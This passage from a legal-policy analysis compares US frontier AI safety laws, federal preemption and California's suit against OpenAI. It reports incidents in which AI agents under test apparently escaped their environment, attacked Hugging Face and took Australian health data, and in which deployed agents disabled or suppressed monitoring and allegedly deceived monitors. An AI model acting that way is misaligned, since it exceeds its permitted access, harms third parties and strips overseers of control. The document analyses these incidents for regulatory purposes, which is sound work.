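OpenAI might also argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, but SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI's report was therefore probably incomplete if it left out a loss-of-control tier that the company had assigned. If OpenAI never assigned one, it probably broke its framework.

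At $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted three releases, or $12 million if it counted 12 missing tiers. No court has considered either allegation, and the public record does not show what OpenAI assessed privately.

### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about the breach and other incidents, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

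California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and too little oversight. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies.

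OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The known cases vary widely. In September, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

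OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out his company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

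The suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community. Neither claim is for SB 53's penalties. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim as an unlawful practice.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, but in this suit he can ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take away any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. He also does not have to connect the breach to a broken framework or a catastrophic risk.

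He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted 100,000 misled customers, the total could reach $500 million.

Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Most of those harms fall outside SB 53 because they did not occur in a single large incident.

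### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The main dates are public. Those for the attack and for OpenAI's discovery come from the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents, under test at the company, attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
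| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials found the breach below SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute supports that view for three of its four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and nobody has reported one. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and no public account of the breach describes harm close to the scale that a catastrophic risk requires. A lawyer could still argue that the risk materialised as soon as the agents attacked another company on their own.

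The fourth kind, deception that subverts a developer's controls, is more arguable. KQED says the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exclusion. In the text AGORA reproduces, the exclusion applies only to the deception clause and covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion would probably not apply if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring.

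However, leaving the test environment through a security flaw is not necessarily deception. Bonta alleges in general terms that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. He would have to show that these agents did this too, and that their conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, for the breach to fall within the clause. An attack by hundreds of agents that went unnoticed for days is decent evidence of the increased risk.

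An incident that OpenAI reported in October may fit the clause better. The company had found that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Because the agents were already in use, the exclusion for tests would not obviously apply. It is unclear whether they used deception or just switched something off. If they deceived OpenAI and the risk was serious enough, the company had 15 days to tell the state. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether it filed one.

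SB 53 requires incident reports on unreleased frontier models too, and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The transparency report does depend on release. One model in the attack had not been released, so no transparency report was due yet. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, needed one when OpenAI made it available to customers, but not for an internal test. The break-in at Hugging Face did not count as deployment either, because OpenAI had not made a model available for Hugging Face to use.

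OpenAI's framework also applied during the test, because it has to cover internal use. If it promised the isolation or monitoring that Bonta alleges was missing, he could seek an SB 53 penalty even though the breach was not a reportable incident. He could seek one over the internal policies he accuses OpenAI of breaking only if those policies were part of the framework.

### The Australian health data

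According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. The data reportedly came from a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Those two dates are less certain than the ones for Hugging Face.

The legal answer is much the same. Taking people's health data is serious, but when it causes no injury and no loss above $1 billion, it must be reported in California only if the deception clause applies. The transparency report is irrelevant if the models were being tested, as they were in the other incidents Bonta describes.

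The deadlines are based on the assumption that OpenAI had enough information for a reasonable belief on the day it discovered each event. Only SB 53 was in force at the time, so the table shows how the other texts would have applied as worded.

| Wording | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable; if it were, by 4 August | Probably not reportable; if it were, by a date between 16 August and 15 September |
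| Amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | The same; if reportable, by 23 July | The same; if reportable, by a date between 4 August and 3 September |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Probably reportable, by 23 July | Probably reportable, by a date between 4 August and 3 September |

New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines but use California's definition, so their laws would probably not have required a report of either event. New York's law may not apply to an unreleased model that a company develops and tests only in California. The result is different under the FRONTIER Act, which does not require an injury. Agents that leave a test and enter another organisation's systems should qualify as a loss of control under that Act.

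Notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline if OpenAI discovered the access at any time in August. In any case, telling Australia would not count as a report to California. SB 53 also does not require a developer to warn the victim. It lets the state share incident reports with other American officials but does not mention sharing them with foreign governments or the organisations that a model attacked.

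### Detection and the reporting threshold

OpenAI told the public within a day of connecting its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which had begun nine days earlier. In the Australian case, discovery took at least a month. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little to shorten these earlier delays, and a company that monitors its tests poorly may never find anything to report.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Both incidents fit that description. In September, the company also published its own framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its agents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain",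 Reuters reports.

Governor Newsom went further on 18 September, ordering state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked for recommendations on a kill switch, outside evaluators and independent verification of frameworks, and raised the possibility of a special legislative session. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, contained versions of some of these measures. Its author, Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but that the work is not finished.

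OpenAI's figure of more than 80 gives a rough idea of how many reports a broader rule might produce. If that were one year's total and five developers had similar records, the state would receive about 400 reports a year, or eight a week. A small office could read them all but not investigate each in depth. The number would probably rise at first as developers monitored their tests more closely. Officials would have to avoid treating the companies that monitor most closely as the most dangerous because they file more reports.

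### What the first official summaries could add

The Office of Emergency Services must deliver its first summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. The summary could be nearly empty if developers reported only what SB 53 requires, even though one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times that year.

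The office can prevent some misunderstanding by publishing more than a total. It could publish how many reports came from developers and how many from the public, how many met the definition and on which ground, how many involved internal use, and how long developers took to discover each incident. For example, "two reports from developers, both of deception during internal use, and nine from the public, none of which qualified" would be much more useful than "two incidents". The statute leaves most of this to the office. Such choices will also have consequences outside the state, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

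The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due from the same date. It only has to cover reports that covered employees make under SB 53's own chapter, so it may leave out a report under section 1102.5 from an engineer outside the safety team who says a developer violated its framework. A low number could mean that developers had few problems, that few employees count as covered, or that staff were afraid to report. A breakdown by subject would make the summary more useful. If several employees reported framework violations and no penalty case followed, legislators would have good reason to ask the attorney general why.

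## Where do the laws overlap, and would federal law replace them?

The three state laws share much of their wording, and the FRONTIER Act borrows from all of them. The table compares what they require of a large developer.

| Provision | SB 53 (California) | Amended RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model test | Over 10^26 FLOP | The same | The same | The same |
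| Size test | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | The same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | From 2028 | Yes, within federal minimum rules |
| Transparency report | At release | At release | At release, machine-readable | At release, machine-readable |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
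| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, more kinds of incident |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, plus adequacy assessments for the largest |
| Whistleblowers | Own chapter | General labour law only | Own provisions | None |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Yes | Every year |
| Fees | None | Share of the state's costs | Share of the state's costs | Cost of the register |
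| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |
| Emergency order | None | None | None | Secretary of Commerce |

All four texts would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, describe each new model in a transparency report, send officials regular summaries of internal risk, and report critical safety incidents. A company that already complies with California's law has little new to write for the other two states.

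The shorter deadline means a company needs someone on call at weekends. If its engineers find strong evidence of an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the New York and Illinois reports are due by 6 p.m. on Monday. The audit is probably the largest new expense, and among the states only Illinois requires it. Whistleblower rules differ the most, because New York relies on its general labour law and the federal bill has no such rules.

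Under the registration rule in the New York State Senate's text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. The federal statement would contain nearly the same information.

New York also charges large developers the full cost of administering the act, while the federal fee would cover only the register. If New York's office spent $6 million a year and six developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

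### One programme for every state

None of these texts forbids anything another requires, so a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. Suppose Larkspur does this in 2028, when all three state laws are fully in force and Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law.

| Part of the programme | Strictest state rule | What Larkspur still does separately |
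| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | New York's demand for detail | Nothing |
| Transparency report | Illinois's machine-readable format | Nothing |
| Incident reports | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Sends each report to four offices, two of them in Illinois |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months | Files 12 a year, four in each state |
| Audit | Illinois's yearly audit | Sends the redacted report to two Illinois offices |
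| Whistleblower channel | California's anonymous channel | Gives California's covered employees their notices |
| Registration | None that serves every state | Files a statement and pays a fee in New York and in Illinois |

Most of the separate work is sending the same document to different addresses. Larkspur could open its anonymous channel to contractors and to staff outside the safety team, though no state requires this. Doing so would not give a contractor in California a right to sue over retaliation, because a company policy can't extend a statute.

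If Larkspur uses a common framework for all three states, a promise it adds to satisfy New York also binds it in California and Illinois. If the company breaks that promise, all three attorneys general can seek a penalty.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, Larkspur would need to change its programme in one substantive way, by looking for stolen weights and loss of control even where nobody was hurt. Its staff could use the federal definition for every investigation and then decide which findings the states also need.

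OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework looks like an attempt at such a common document. It covers four kinds of risk, one of which, harmful manipulation, is not among the causes of catastrophic risk in the state laws. The European code of practice lists the same four risks and calls for measurable risk tiers, so OpenAI seems to have based the framework on the code and used it in California too.

California may be able to enforce promises that OpenAI made with European regulators in mind. The case for enforcement is strong for loss of control, which both SB 53 and the European rules cover. It is less certain for manipulation, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks. OpenAI could argue that its manipulation tier is outside the part of the document that SB 53 makes binding.

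OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, and much of the dispute over its missing risk tiers is about how the two documents relate. A company with several safety policies could avoid such a dispute by stating in each policy which law it is meant to satisfy.

### When one law accepts another

New York lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting rule by following a federal standard. The office in the Department of Financial Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow that standard, and sends New York a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal government. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power to designate federal standards.

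A developer that declares its intent to meet the federal standard and then fails to do so violates New York law. The office can designate even nonbinding guidance, so New York could enforce a voluntary federal standard against any company that chose it.

These clauses cover only incident reports, not frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. They also accept only federal standards, so a report that Larkspur files in California does not count in New York, even though the two states define an incident identically.

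California's SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the Legislature's digest of the act. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, therefore can't add its own audit requirement for catastrophic risk.

### Federal ceilings and floors

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can make its rule a ceiling, which stops states from adding duties, or a floor, which lets them go further. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples of ceilings. States may not regulate airlines' prices, routes or services, and federal law sharply limits their power to regulate emissions from new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

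In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 to drop a version of it from a budget bill (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Unlike that attempt, the 2026 proposals would put federal rules in place of the state laws they displace.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. An explanatory document from Representative Lori Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The draft would also have displaced a California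 law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

States would keep their powers over the use of AI and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. If the bill passed in 2026, preemption would end in December 2029. Trahan defended this time limit in an interview with Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), because she expected it to force Congress to revisit the law. But the federal transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress deadlocked in 2029, developers would be left with state laws that states had been unable to update for three years.

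### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace

The FRONTIER Act has no time limit. Under section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of three areas:

- the disclosure of information about catastrophic risks and how a developer tests for and manages them;
- outside audits, assessments and verification, including any registration or approval that a state demands as a condition of development or release;
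- reports to government about safety incidents.

Rep. Lori Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause's text is less clear because of the word "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they have existed since January 2026. A developer would answer that a state can only "enforce" a law that already exists, so the ban must cover existing laws too. The summary supports the developer's reading, but a court would start with the text.

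The dates could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply from enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. If the same text became law on 1 March 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their framework rules that day, although the federal duty would not begin until 1 March 2028. Congress could prevent this by delaying section 9 until the federal duties apply.

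Section 9 also covers more developers than the rest of the bill. The federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP, but the ban protects anyone who builds or owns "an artificial intelligence model". If California tried to make a small company publish its tests of a model that designs viruses, Section 9 would probably block the requirement, and the FRONTIER Act would require nothing of the company. However, the section's headings refer to "frontier AI", so a court might read it more narrowly. The simplest fix would be to write "frontier model" throughout.

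In other ways the clause is narrow. It covers rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports. Read literally, section 9 would stop a state from making a developer publish its safety policy, but it would not stop a state from banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as in SB 1047, or from requiring that developers be able to shut a model down. A developer could still ask a court to strike down such a ban by arguing that it conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole.

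California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, since it relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Section 9 expressly exempts generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers".

### Would the state whistleblower chapters survive?

Section 9 does not mention whistleblowers, and SB 53's ban on punishing employees does not obviously fall within any of the three areas the section preempts. The first and third areas concern what "a developer" discloses or reports, while a whistleblower is an employee who reports on the developer. A developer might argue that SB 53's chapter on employees is preempted anyway, because it targets AI developers and so is not one of the general laws that the section exempts. But a state law needs that exemption only if it first falls within one of the three areas.

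The drafting history also suggests that the FRONTIER Act would leave state whistleblower protections in place. The explanation of the June draft listed whistleblower protection among the standards that belonged at the federal level, and the draft contained federal protections to replace the state ones. The FRONTIER Act includes neither that statement nor the federal protections. It would be odd for Congress to remove the states' protections by implication without replacing them.

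The ban on retaliation would therefore probably survive, but federal law is more likely to replace some of the rules around it. SB 53 requires a large developer to give a person who anonymously reports a danger monthly updates on how it is dealing with that danger. Those updates could count as disclosing the developer's practices for managing catastrophic risk to an "other person", which falls within the first area.

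Even if the whistleblower chapter survived intact, it might protect fewer reports. It covers employees who report either a violation of SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements or a danger from catastrophic risk. If California could no longer enforce those rules, they might no longer bind the developer, and an employee who reported a violation might lose protection. Employees could still report a danger from catastrophic risk under the chapter.

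California's older section 1102.5 would fill much of the gap, because it also covers suspected violations of federal law. An engineer who learned that Larkspur had broken its federal framework could report that to an agency and still be protected, since section 1102.5 applies to all employers and section 9 would not displace it. Section 9 would not displace New York's section 740 either. Congress could make this clearer by adding one sentence to section 9 that preserves state laws against retaliation.

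### Displacing only weaker laws

Trahan's rewrite of the bill would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The federal law would then set something close to a minimum standard instead of a maximum. Deciding which state laws count as less stringent will be difficult.

A federal deadline of 72 hours would replace California's 15-day deadline because it is stricter. The audit requirements are harder to compare. Illinois's audit covers more of the developer's duties, but the federal one would give the auditor more access, so a court could call either one stricter.

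Congress could also tell courts to compare whole laws. California might then lose its whistleblower rules because its deadline was too long, which would make little sense. A rule-by-rule comparison would keep the whistleblower rules, since the July text contains no federal counterpart.

The SAFE AI Act outline would let states go further. That avoids most disputes over which laws remain in force, but a developer would still have to meet every stricter state rule. Either proposal would make the equivalence clauses much more useful. New York could designate the federal incident rule as equivalent, and Larkspur would then file one federal report and send New York a copy.

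### Executive Order 14365 and the courts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had failed to pass a ban on state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered onerous.

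The order does not cancel any state law. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser told MS NOW (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*) that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge such laws. He is right that an order can't create new law for the task force to enforce, but the Justice Department can still sue under existing law. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force's founding memo gives three grounds for a challenge, which are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise illegal.

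The Justice Department has since sided with xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in two challenges to state AI laws, neither of which is a frontier law. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The department joined the case two weeks later and argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July, Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

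As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Its equal protection argument would not fit them, because they do not mention race or sex. Two of xAI's own arguments against Colorado would fit better: that forced disclosures violated the company's freedom of speech, and that the state was regulating conduct outside its borders.

The frontier laws force developers to publish documents, and SB 53 has no territorial limit, so a suit against SB 53 would be plausible but far from certain to succeed. The documents are mostly factual accounts of a company's own practices, and courts have been more willing to let governments require these than statements of opinion. In 2023, the Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge a state law for its effects outside the state. It upheld California's rules on pork, although nearly all the affected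 farms were in other states.

### The case for one national rule

When he signed the order, Trump argued that companies could not compete with China if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026)). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, also warned of a patchwork of fifty laws. The trade associations Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council backed the draft too.

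This complaint is exaggerated as a description of the frontier laws. There are three, they are nearly identical, and none requires a developer to get a state's approval for a model. But it could become more accurate. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November 2026 elections, and Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster than Congress. If 15 states copied the rule on internal-use summaries, Larkspur would file 60 summaries a year. Small differences in definitions would matter more than the paperwork, because staff would have to judge each incident against 15 definitions.

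A better argument is that the federal government is the right body for some of this work. It has classified knowledge of weapons that no state agency has. Incident reports are also sensitive, and each office that holds a copy gives hackers another target. Trahan told Hendrix that one federal standard makes sense for training models, while states should control how people use the finished product. But she added that "a preemption provision in a bill with no meaningful federal standard is a moratorium."

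### The case for state laws

Opponents of preemption include unions and AI safety groups. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's version a "generational mistake" because it would make states' current protections the most they could ever require. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, opposed any attempt to "tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that its protections were too limited to justify displacing state laws.

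The frontier laws are good evidence for this side. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then shortened the deadline for reports, Illinois added an audit, and the FRONTIER Act copied both. If Cruz's ten-year ban had passed in 2025, Congress would have had none of these laws to copy.

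States are also a safeguard against a federal government that does not want to enforce its own law. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting state attorneys general sue, but a federal case over the same violations would stop their suits. A state with its own statute can enforce it whatever the federal government decides to do.

A federal floor is the better choice while nobody knows which safety rules work, and section 9 is too broad to be a good ceiling even for those who want one. The companies have a fair complaint about duplicate filings, which Congress could address without displacing any duty by creating a single federal portal that forwards incident reports and internal-use summaries to the states entitled to them. Larkspur would then file four summaries a year, however many states had passed a law. California and New York could also act without Congress by each amending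 its equivalence clause to accept reports already filed under the other's law.
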